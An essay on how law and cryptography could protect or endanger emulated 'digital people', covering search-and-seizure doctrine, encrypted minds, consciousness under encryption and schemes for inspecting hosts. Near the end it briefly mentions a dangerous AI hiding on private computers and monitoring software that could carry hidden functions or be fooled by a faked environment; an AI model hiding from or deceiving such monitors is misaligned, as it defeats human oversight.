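The case also complicates the contrast between privacy and integrity, because the Court said that "private life" includes a person's physical and moral integrity. A European lawyer could therefore object to both snooping and editing as breaches of privacy. They would still be different wrongs, and a court would probably expect stronger laws against editing.

The duty to protect applies to forced work too. Siliadin v. France (2005) concerned a couple in Paris who had made a teenager from Togo work almost 15 hours a day for years without pay. The Court held that France had failed her because its criminal law did not effectively punish what the couple had done. It called her treatment servitude, not slavery, because they had not exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her. That is a narrower reading of slavery than the one Allain finds in international courts today.

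Under the test from Osman v. the United Kingdom (1998), a European state fails in its duty to protect a life from crime only if it knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk and did not take reasonable steps. Like the Convention against Torture, this duty gives little help to somebody whose existence is a secret.

No digital person has existed, so no court has applied any of these rules to one. The rules all protect a "person", "everyone" or "no one", and a court would first have to decide whether those words can include software. If it decided that they could not, the rules would not protect the woman, and the law would treat her as a file held by her host.

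### How the state reaches a mind through its host

A government can read a digital person without seizing her hardware by ordering her host to do it. For decades American law made this easy when the target was a person's records. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, traces the third-party doctrine to two Supreme Court cases, United States v. Miller (1976), on bank records, and Smith v. Maryland (1979), on the phone numbers a man had dialled. The Court held that police did not need a warrant for either, because the customers had voluntarily given the information to a company. If judges applied the doctrine mechanically to a digital person, who has given a company her entire mind, police could read all of it without a warrant.

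People noticed a milder version of the problem long before uploading was a prospect. In *Your Mind*, a talk at a hacker conference, Rad and Arlen (2009) asked what happens to the legal protection of memories that people keep on phones and servers, and warned that "your mind and your memory isn't necessarily your own". They went through eight places to store data, from a Google document to a laptop in its owner's possession, and concluded that the data was exposed in every one.

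Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* criticizes the doctrine because it left information that a customer shared on strictly limited terms as open to the government as information shared without any terms. Even if the cloud company had promised the woman complete confidentiality by contract, the police could still have read her.

The Supreme Court began to retreat in 2018, in Carpenter v. United States. Police had obtained months of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, which generally requires a warrant, even though the records belonged to the phone company. It called its decision narrow, and other courts disagreed about what followed from it, most sharply over geofence warrants, which make a company identify the phones that were near a crime. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New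 Orleans held that such warrants were unconstitutional, while a panel of the federal appeals court in Richmond held that getting two hours of a man's location data from Google was not a search. In 2025, the lawyer William Fallon reports, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in "unprotected Google search records".

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed the decision in the Richmond case, *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had asked Google for anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres, narrowed the list, and obtained identifying information for three people, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he had volunteered his location to Google and that two hours of location data was too little to matter. The Court rejected both arguments. Google had recorded his position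 about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and the police could use such records to trace the past movements of anyone they chose. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test, under which the third-party doctrine no longer applies if the data are highly sensitive and the customer did not share them for the company's own control and use. A digital person's data would easily meet the first condition. The regular archive copies that Hanson imagines would give the police fewer records a day than the 720 Google kept on Chatrie, but each would be a snapshot of her whole mind. The police could run a copy from the night of the crime and ask her what she was doing.

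The second part is less certain, because the woman wants the company to use her state, which it must do to run her. Her lawyer would argue that she wants it to compute with her memories but not look at them. Encryption would support that argument, since people don't encrypt what they want the company to read. The word "unprotected" in the Pennsylvania decision suggests that precautions might matter there too.

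Her lawyer could also use an argument from Justice Neil Gorsuch. According to CyberScoop, he agreed with the result in Chatrie but reasoned that the location data was the man's own property, one of the "papers" and "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects. The amendment also protects "persons" and "houses", and a snapshot of a woman in her secure home might be any of the four. If a judge decided that the snapshot was her person, a police officer's copying it would be more like arresting her than searching her desk.

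All of this depends on how broadly later courts apply Chatrie. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent predicted "seismic waves" from the ruling. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, points out that banks and telephones were also indispensable to daily life when the Court refused to protect their records, so it isn't clear why indispensability should protect phone data now.

Even if the woman won every argument, the police could still get a warrant. The cloud company would then have to hand her over, and the judge could order it not to tell her. If encryption kept the host from reading her, the company could hand over only a file of apparently random numbers. Encryption would also prevent the company from volunteering her memories, which the Fourth Amendment would not.

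The police might then try to compel someone else. If her brother held the key, they could go to him, and he could not refuse on her behalf by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Rad and Arlen told people who encrypted their own data, "You'll give up the key." A court might also try to make a chip maker vouch for a false enclave, or take the clinic's old readable file. If her home is obfuscated and no old copies exist, nobody has a key to surrender. The police would have to message her and question her as they would a biological witness.

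### What entitles anyone to look inside?

A state that wants access to a digital person's mind will usually cite crime prevention or public safety. These are serious reasons, since she might be planning a murder or be the only witness to one. But the law limits how officials may act on them. A proper warrant is based on evidence, limits where officers may search and what they may take, and needs the approval of a judge who is not part of the investigation. If the search was unlawful, she can often challenge it afterwards.

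A private host's grounds for inspecting a digital person differ from the state's, because the host owns or rents the machine and she has signed a contract. Rad and Arlen made the same distinction for ordinary data, treating it as a matter of property on a person's own disk and of contract on somebody else's. Neither property nor contract requires the host to suspect her of anything or to ask a judge.

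Even if the state's argument means a host must let the police inspect a digital person, it does not follow that the host should be able to do so itself. A police warrant to search a tenant's flat does not entitle her landlord to read her diary. The warrant permits one search, for one purpose, by people who have to account for it, whereas a cloud administrator's access is permanent and has no particular purpose.

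The state cannot rely on the host's argument either. Suppose the woman has agreed that engineers may inspect part of her computational state if her program crashes. She has given permission only to those engineers, and only for repairs, much as a patient who lets a surgeon see her has not agreed to be seen by the police. The third-party doctrine made the mistake of treating disclosure to a company as disclosure to the government.

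Property and contract also give a host only limited rights over a digital person. Owning the machine may entitle a company to choose its customers and charge them, but not to tamper with their minds, just as an innkeeper who may turn a guest away may not operate on one who is asleep upstairs. The company may legitimately want to know that the digital person pays and isn't using its network to attack others, but it can check both from its electricity meters and network traffic, without opening her mind. Since 1911 the US Supreme Court has held that a state may not use its criminal law to make people work off a debt or complete a labour contract, so a contractual promise to work for ever would not let the company force her to do so.

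A host might answer that it also cares about public safety. OpenMind, the imaginary company that reads and edits its emulation Emma to make her safe, has the same kind of reason as a police force, so it is reasonable to ask it to accept the same kind of limits, including approval from outsiders and a way for Emma to object. OpenMind could reply that nobody yet knows what Emma wants, so waiting for evidence against her would be reckless. States sometimes act without individual suspicion too, for example when they quarantine travellers during an epidemic, but they do it under public rules and for a fixed time. OpenMind's reason might justify a quarantine of that kind, but it would not justify leaving every decision about Emma to the company that profits from her.

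No reason of this kind justifies torture. Under the UN Convention against Torture, not even war or a public emergency is an excuse, and the UN Committee against Torture specifically rejects appeals to public safety. If a government may not torture the woman to prevent a bombing, a company can hardly claim the right to torture her because she owes it rent.

Someone's opinion about encrypted phones is therefore a poor guide to their opinion about encrypted minds. A person who thinks police with a warrant should be able to open any phone could still want to prevent hosts from accessing the digital people they run. Bostrom and Shulman hold a similar pair of views. They think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers, partly because a host could imprison or mistreat somebody there unseen. Whether encryption can let an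 inspector in while keeping the host out is a separate technical question.

### When the host is a government, or as strong as one

Suppose a government runs the woman in a public data centre. On paper she is much safer than with the cloud company, because every right she has against the state is now a right against her host. The ban on official torture and the rules on searches apply directly. The government could not escape them by hiring a contractor to detain her, because the UN Committee against Torture treats the staff of private detention centres as acting in an official capacity.

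But the state that would have to enforce her rights might also violate them. It could read her conversations with her lawyer, or restore her to a state in which she had never hired one. She would also need every later government to respect her rights. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rates but on digital timescales, anyone living an ordinary human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them. Encryption that keeps out her host would also keep out the police, so in this case protection from a host and privacy against the state require the same thing.

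A digital person's legal protection is weakest against punishment. The Thirteenth Amendment permits involuntary servitude as punishment for a crime, and both treaty definitions of torture exclude pain that comes only from lawful sanctions. A government could sentence her to one year in prison and run her at a thousand times human speed, so that she would serve a thousand years of her own time. Other rules against cruel punishment might stop this, but no court has had to decide whether a sentence is measured in calendar time or in the time the prisoner experiences.

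A private host could also become as powerful as a state, for example if a company ran 50 million people, wrote the rules they lived by and settled their disputes. In Marsh v. Alabama (1946), the US Supreme Court treated a shipbuilding company that owned an entire town as a government, and held that it could not have a Jehovah's Witness prosecuted for handing out leaflets on the pavement. But the Court has since kept that precedent narrow. In 2019 it repeated that performing a public function makes a private body count as the state only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function. In 2020 a federal appeals court refused to treat YouTube as a government despite its size. Running minds is not a traditional function of government, so the company might have a state's power over its residents but few of a state's constitutional duties.

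The International Criminal Court might be more flexible, because the policy behind a crime against humanity can be an organisation's as well as a state's. Its judges disagreed in 2010, in a case about post-election violence in Kenya, over whether such an organisation has to resemble a state. A company with 50 million residents might meet either standard. The Court tries only individuals, so it would have to prosecute the company's executives.

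### When only the state can help

Privacy against the state can protect the host. If a thief keeps a stolen copy of a digital person in his flat, the copy cannot call for help, and probably only the police could lawfully force their way in. But the Fourth Amendment protects the thief's home and computer, so officers need evidence before they can search them, and the copy cannot give them any. Biological people have faced the same difficulty. Respect for family privacy long gave police a reason to stay out of violent homes, which protected abusers more than their victims.

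The thief can use encryption too. If he encrypts his disk and keeps the key, he hides his prisoner from the police but can still read and edit her himself. Her own encryption would hide her mind from him. To an officer who seizes the computer, both would look like random numbers. A law that banned all encryption the police could not break would expose the thief, but it would also take away the only protection that works while his victim is still in his flat.

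## Could encryption hide an abused mind?

If encrypting a digital person stopped her from being conscious, encryption could neither protect her nor hide her abuse. Encrypting her would kill her, and nobody would notice, because the program would still produce the same output she would have.

This doubt arises for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and obfuscation, which keep her state unreadable even during the calculation, but not for an enclave, which decrypts her state before computing with it.

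### A key in another galaxy

*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a thought experiment invented by his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody runs a simulation of your brain under FHE and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the machine appears to turn random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether it would still be "silently producing your consciousness".

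Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, which she posted under the name jessicata, argues that it probably would. She assumes that an unencrypted emulation on a digital computer can be conscious, and that FHE is secure, which researchers generally believe but haven't proved. The rest of the argument goes in small steps:

1. Encrypt the emulation, but leave the key beside the machine. Anyone who likes can decrypt the result, so the encryption hides nothing in practice. It is one more layer of software between the emulation and the chip, and computers run programs through such layers all the time.
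2. Move the key one centimetre away. If the emulation was conscious before, it should still be. Repeat this until the key is a light year away, which takes nearly a billion billion moves.
3. Destroy the key. If the emulation was conscious while the key was a light year away, it should still be conscious when there is no key at all.

To defend the first step, Taylor imagines an employer who encrypts emulated workers and decrypts only the finished work, hoping that nobody has to experience doing it. She doubts this would succeed, especially if the work included writing papers about consciousness. In the second step, if the key's distance mattered, somebody could run the whole computation with the key far away, then bring it back and decrypt the complete record of a conscious life that nobody had lived.

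The third step assumes that a person's experience can't depend on an event a light year away that she can't detect. Somebody might also guess the key a year after it was destroyed. It would be odd if her consciousness had stopped when the key was destroyed and started again because of a lucky guess.

In the earlier example of the encrypted neuron, the cloud company turned 50,243 and 30,127 into 271,237. Decrypting these numbers with the brother's key, 10,007, shows that the neuron's charge rose from 8 to 12. *Representation biases* (2025) gives the general rule that each step of an encrypted computation produces something that decrypts to the same step of the original. The company didn't need the key to raise the neuron's charge, though the brother can use it to see what happened.

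A key has to make sense of every step of a computation. This requirement answers a familiar objection to finding minds in computations, that an ingenious person can interpret almost any set of numbers as almost anything. If one key showed a happy woman and another a miserable one, neither would have much claim to be the truth. But a wrong key of 7,001 fails on a single neuron. It shows the same three numbers as a charge of 36, signals of 23 and a result of 99. Three times 36 plus four times 23 is 200, which this cipher would show as 0, so a neuron following its rule could not have produced the 99. A wrong key for a whole mind would have to pass this test for billions of neurons at every step.

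### Where the argument might fail

Several objections challenge the assumption that a digital computer can be conscious. *Consciousness* (2014) applies integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts act on one another as a whole. On this theory, simulating a brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer's own physical circuits would probably form many tiny systems, each with very little consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman reject this theory because they think a plausible account of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it, and an emulation would talk about it for the same reasons as the original.

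*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness is a computation, but concludes that it must be a "mortal" one, specific to the hardware it runs on. If so, nobody could write it as a program. The paper leaves open whether its result settles the question for AI.

Aaronson explores a different requirement, that a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly turn microscopic events into lasting records. Those events would happen outside the encryption and leak information about the mind, so a fully encrypted mind might not be conscious. He doesn't claim to know that this view is correct, and he opens his talk by asking his audience not to take it seriously. The view also has an uncomfortable consequence for digital people, because if everything in a computation can be reversed, he suggests, its operator might be able to "untorture" someone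 by running the torture backwards.

All three objections seem to count against an unencrypted emulation on an ordinary computer as well. They give no reason to think that encrypting a conscious digital person would make her lose consciousness.

Encryption would not hide an abused mind if encrypted emulations weren't conscious. Someone can believe this and still accept that other emulations are conscious, a position Taylor calls "picky quasi-functionalism". The position need not be arbitrary. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that the question is whether a system has the same internal causal organisation as the brain, and that calling it a simulation doesn't settle this. Someone could argue that an encrypted emulation fails that test, because fully homomorphic encryption masks each neuron's charge with noise and much of the machine's work, such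 as bootstrapping, corresponds to nothing in a brain.

A host can torture an encrypted mind it cannot read only because each encrypted number still affects the others as the original did. This suggests that the mind's organisation survives encryption, though it doesn't prove that anybody feels the torture.

A sceptic can also use Taylor's argument to reject its assumption that digital computers can be conscious. If the steps are sound, but it is absurd that random-looking numbers with no key anywhere could be in pain, that assumption must be false. Whether to reject the assumption or accept that such numbers could be in pain depends on which conclusion seems harder to believe.

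Taylor herself finds it strange that someone who knew every physical fact about the machine could not work out what the mind was feeling in any practical amount of time. She thinks this may mean that reality contains more than physics describes. J Bostock, commenting on her essay, saw less of a problem and asked why knowing a brain's physical state should let anyone compute its contents efficiently. That seems reasonable, since a fact can be real but hard to find. Whatever it means for physics, the difficulty is serious for anyone trying to rescue a victim, because examining the hardware atom by atom would not reveal whether the mind was happy or suffering.

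### A victim under somebody else's key

The cryptographer Rogaway (2015) wrote that "cryptography rearranges power". Encryption gives control to whoever has the key, who need not be the digital person or someone she trusts.

Suppose the man who bought the stolen copy of the woman runs her inside an enclave, with a program he wrote and a key he controls. The program can hurt her and show him her reactions, while everyone else sees only encrypted data. If the enclave is in his flat, he is her host. If he rents it from an honest cloud company, the company can switch the machine off, but because of the encryption it has no evidence that he is hurting her.

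He could also use FHE, although the woman would run extremely slowly. The company would be torturing her for him without being able to see what it was doing to her. It might still recognise the program as an emulation from the steps it was carrying out. To prevent that, he could encrypt the program along with her and have the company run a general-purpose interpreter, which would slow her down further.

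*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that secret abuse of digital minds could be worse than the secret torture of animals that is already possible, because somebody could design a digital mind to suffer more intensely than any animal can, and probably for longer. It also predicts that computing hardware will become so plentiful that private citizens own a great deal of it. The essay suggests that preventing abuse completely would probably take intensive monitoring, but leaves open how to do that without destroying privacy or concentrating power.

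### The case for governing every computer

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively think society must govern all the hardware that could house digital minds, which would require somebody to monitor privately owned computers. They propose something like child protection services. The comparison fits because abused children also live in private places with the people who hurt them, and often can't report it. Chomanski points out that existing child protection has a weak record, but few people conclude from this that outsiders should ignore what happens to children at home.

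Bostrom and Shulman give reasons besides cruelty for monitoring computers. A stolen mind may contain skills that a digital person and her copies need to earn a living, and a dangerous AI might be hiding on somebody's computer. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that governments might have to enforce laws on wages, workplace safety, gambling, prostitution and drugs inside computers if most people live there. That should worry even those who support monitoring to prevent torture, because once officials can enter every computer to look for torture victims, other officials will want to use the same access to enforce gambling laws.

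The monitoring might have to cover thoughts as well. When a human novelist imagines a prisoner, nobody suffers, because the imagined prisoner isn't detailed enough to be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman worry that a powerful digital mind could imagine someone in enough detail to create a second conscious being, then abuse that being inside its own mind. They call this "mind crime". It could happen even without cruelty, for example if a digital actor playing a grieving man created an inner model of the character that really grieved, while the actor felt fine.

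Encrypted execution makes this problem worse, because a digital person could hold another, unprotected person captive inside her own encrypted environment. The encryption that keeps her host out would then also keep rescuers from reaching the captive.

### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest reconciling monitoring with privacy by using a digital mind as an inspector. It would get full access to a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection, which a human inspector couldn't do. The inspector's program could be open source, so that anyone could check what it looked for and passed on.

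An enclave could make this kind of inspection possible for encrypted minds. The key holder would release the key only to an enclave running the approved inspector, and the enclave would output only "crime" or "clear". The host would not see the woman's thoughts or the inspector's.

A single word can still reveal a lot to somebody who chooses the question. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so an official who could keep sending the inspector back with new questions could gradually extract a secret. A government could also make disloyalty a crime and use the same inspector to search every mind for it, even if the inspector forgot what it saw afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman themselves suggest that an AI might violate somebody's privacy just by working out her inner thoughts, before it tells anyone.

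The inspector might also have a hidden function that ordinary people couldn't find in the source code. For software that enforces treaties, Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less expert side write it and the more expert side check it, so that neither side has to detect tricks by a more expert one. Likewise, a charity for digital people could write the inspector and government engineers could check it, if the charity were competent enough to write it.

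The inspector would miss anyone on a machine it didn't know about. It could also miss someone on a machine it visited, because the host might show it a fake room with a contented occupant. It would have to account for all of the machine's computing power and reject any unexplained block of random numbers. It would also need to recognise suffering in minds much less familiar than a human emulation, including minds inside other minds.

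False alarms would be a problem even with an excellent inspector. Suppose there are a billion machines, and a thousand of them contain a victim. The inspector finds 99% of the victims and wrongly accuses only one innocent host in 10,000. It makes 990 correct accusations and about 100,000 false ones. If human officers open every accused host's machine, nearly all the people whose privacy they invade will have innocent hosts.

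People have proposed a simpler blind inspection for encrypted messages, in which software would use FHE to compare their fingerprints with those of known illegal material. The Internet Society (2023), a non-profit organisation, warned that encrypting the fingerprints could produce more false matches. It also judged FHE impractical for large-scale scanning or for anything that required understanding what a message meant. An inspector of minds would need to understand what it was inspecting, because a new victim's suffering would have no known fingerprint to match.

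### A rescue that nobody can see

If the police find a machine running a victim under FHE and the thief refuses to give up the key, the police may still be able to help her. If they have the scheme's public key, they can encrypt an inspector and connect it to her computation. Inside the encryption, the inspector can work with her thoughts as if they were unencrypted. It can switch off her pain, give her a quiet room, and ask whether she wants to go on.

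But the police would never learn what the inspector found or did, because any report from it would come out encrypted and only the thief could read it. The police would have to decide in advance what the inspector should do for anyone it found. They would then have to keep paying for the machine's electricity without knowing whether it was running a person they had helped or an ordinary program, such as a weather forecast.

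The rescue uses the same weakness that allows blind torture. Anyone else who had the machine and the public key could insert a tormentor instead, and nobody outside could tell the two programs apart. The method wouldn't help a victim in an enclave or an obfuscated program, because both prevent outsiders from altering the computation.

### Inspection when she asks for it

A less intrusive rule would let inspectors in only when the digital person asks. From a secure home, she could send a signed request to an organisation she had chosen. The organisation could then talk to her, or she could open part of her home to an inspector. Either would reveal far less than a routine search of her mind.

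The host could block the request, so silence would have to count as a request too. While she was safe, she could also instruct the organisation to visit once a year, whatever she said at the time. This would resemble Andrea's instruction to Bob about the alcohol cupboard, and it would help if her host later frightened her into sending reassuring messages. However, she might invite an impostor posing as an inspector, or a real inspector who was dishonest, and either could use the visit to get her code.

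Inspection on request leaves out the people who most need it. A victim encrypted under somebody else's key can't send a signed message, and she may not know that inspectors exist. A host that can edit her can also make her refuse them. Even a protected person can't request an inspection on behalf of an unprotected copy of her that a thief keeps.

### Splitting the key

Another possibility is to give parts of the key to several bodies, which would have to agree before anyone could open a digital person's mind. A straight line is enough to show how. Suppose the key is 42. Somebody picks a secret slope of 7 and gives 49 to a court, 56 to a doctors' association and 63 to a foreign charity. These are the heights of the line at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any two bodies can draw the line back to zero and find 42. For example, the court and the doctors can double 49 and subtract 56. One body alone has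 a single point, and lines of every slope pass through it. (Real schemes use much larger numbers and work with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.)

The scheme can require any three of five bodies to combine their shares if it uses a curve instead of a line. If each body independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9%. That is a small risk for one person, but if the same five bodies held shares of everyone's keys, there would be a 0.9% chance that a corrupt group could open every mind in the country. It would therefore be safer for different people to have different trustees, preferably including some they chose themselves and some abroad.

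A corrupt group that recovered a readable snapshot would have all seven powers over her. The trustees could limit this by releasing their shares only to an enclave running the forgetful inspector, which would never let the key out. A government might still be able to pressure all the trustees at once, for example during a war.

Split keys mainly help people whose hosts obey the law. A thief won't register his real key with a court, though he may register a false one. An enclave could test whether a registered key opened the encrypted state, but only if somebody knew the state existed. A government could make it a crime to run an encrypted mind without registering the key, so that police who found one would not have to prove torture. They would still have to show that the data, which would look like random numbers, was a mind. The law would also make criminals of people who kept their keys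 unregistered because they had good reason to fear the government.

### Checking that someone is still running

Outsiders could learn how many computational steps the woman has run without reading her mind. Suppose the protection agency that expects a daily message from her also sends a new random number to her home every morning. The controller that runs her signs the number together with her step count. The host can't reuse an old reply, because nobody knew the number in advance.

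If she takes a thousand steps for each second of her experience, a normal day should add 86.4 million to the count. An unchanged count means she was paused all day, while an increase of 86.4 billion means she ran a thousand times too fast.

A digital person who chooses to sleep for fifty years will have no new steps to report, but the agency can still check that the host has her encrypted file. The agency keeps a fingerprint of each block of the file and asks the host for 500 blocks chosen at random. If the host has lost 1% of the blocks, this check has about a 99.3% chance of detecting the loss.

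These checks reveal little, but the agency would learn when she paused, how fast she lived and which company ran her. A government that obtained those records could use them to find her. Without a single timeline, a second copy could be suffering while the first answered.

The checks detect deletion and neglect much better than cruelty. A torture victim is still running, and her torturer may keep her running very reliably. A person could pass every check while her home was cut off from everyone she loved.

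Attestation could reveal a little more. A law could require every host of an emulation to prove by attestation that she lives in an approved secure home. Outsiders would then know that she controlled her own senses and could pause herself, but they would learn nothing about what she was thinking. However, the body that approved the homes could insist on a backdoor. The law would also miss victims outside registered enclaves and anyone the occupant held prisoner inside her own home.

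Decent hosts might volunteer for such checks without a law, to distinguish themselves from abusive ones. If a thousand hosts out of a million are abusive, and 99% of the decent hosts volunteer but none of the abusive ones do, then about one in eleven of the hosts that refuse would be abusive, compared with one in a thousand overall. Investigators could start with the hosts that refused. But ten out of eleven of those would still be innocent, and if customers and police treated refusal as proof of guilt, hosts would soon have no real choice about volunteering.

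### What each choice costs

None of these methods works against a determined criminal with a private machine unless someone can find the machine and require him to explain what it is running. This is the best argument for mandatory inspection. The victim can't complain, move to another host or pay for protection, and her suffering may be worse than anything that happens to people with bodies. If inspectors need her consent or outside evidence before they can act, she may in practice never get help.

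Mandatory inspection would also give inspectors power over every digital person, including the vast majority whom nobody was abusing. Police who search a human's house can't read her thoughts, but a later government might need only the inspectors' access to copy a digital person's entire mind. Republican philosophers would object even if no inspector ever misused this access, unless she and others could effectively control the inspectors.

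Comparing numbers doesn't settle the matter. In one invented example, 10,000 of ten billion digital people are hidden victims. Inspection would rescue half of the victims, but there is a 1% chance that a future government would use it to enslave everybody. On these figures, inspection looks reckless, because it would rescue 5,000 people but create an expected 100 million new victims.

But one criminal with a warehouse could run a million copies of a single victim at a thousand times human speed, inflicting a billion years of torture in one calendar year. If inspection would reliably find such warehouses, and its controls made a government takeover much less likely than 1%, the comparison could favour inspection. Nobody knows how reliable inspection would be or how likely a takeover is. Hidden victims also can't join the debate to say they would welcome inspection, while digital people who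 fear it can say so in public.
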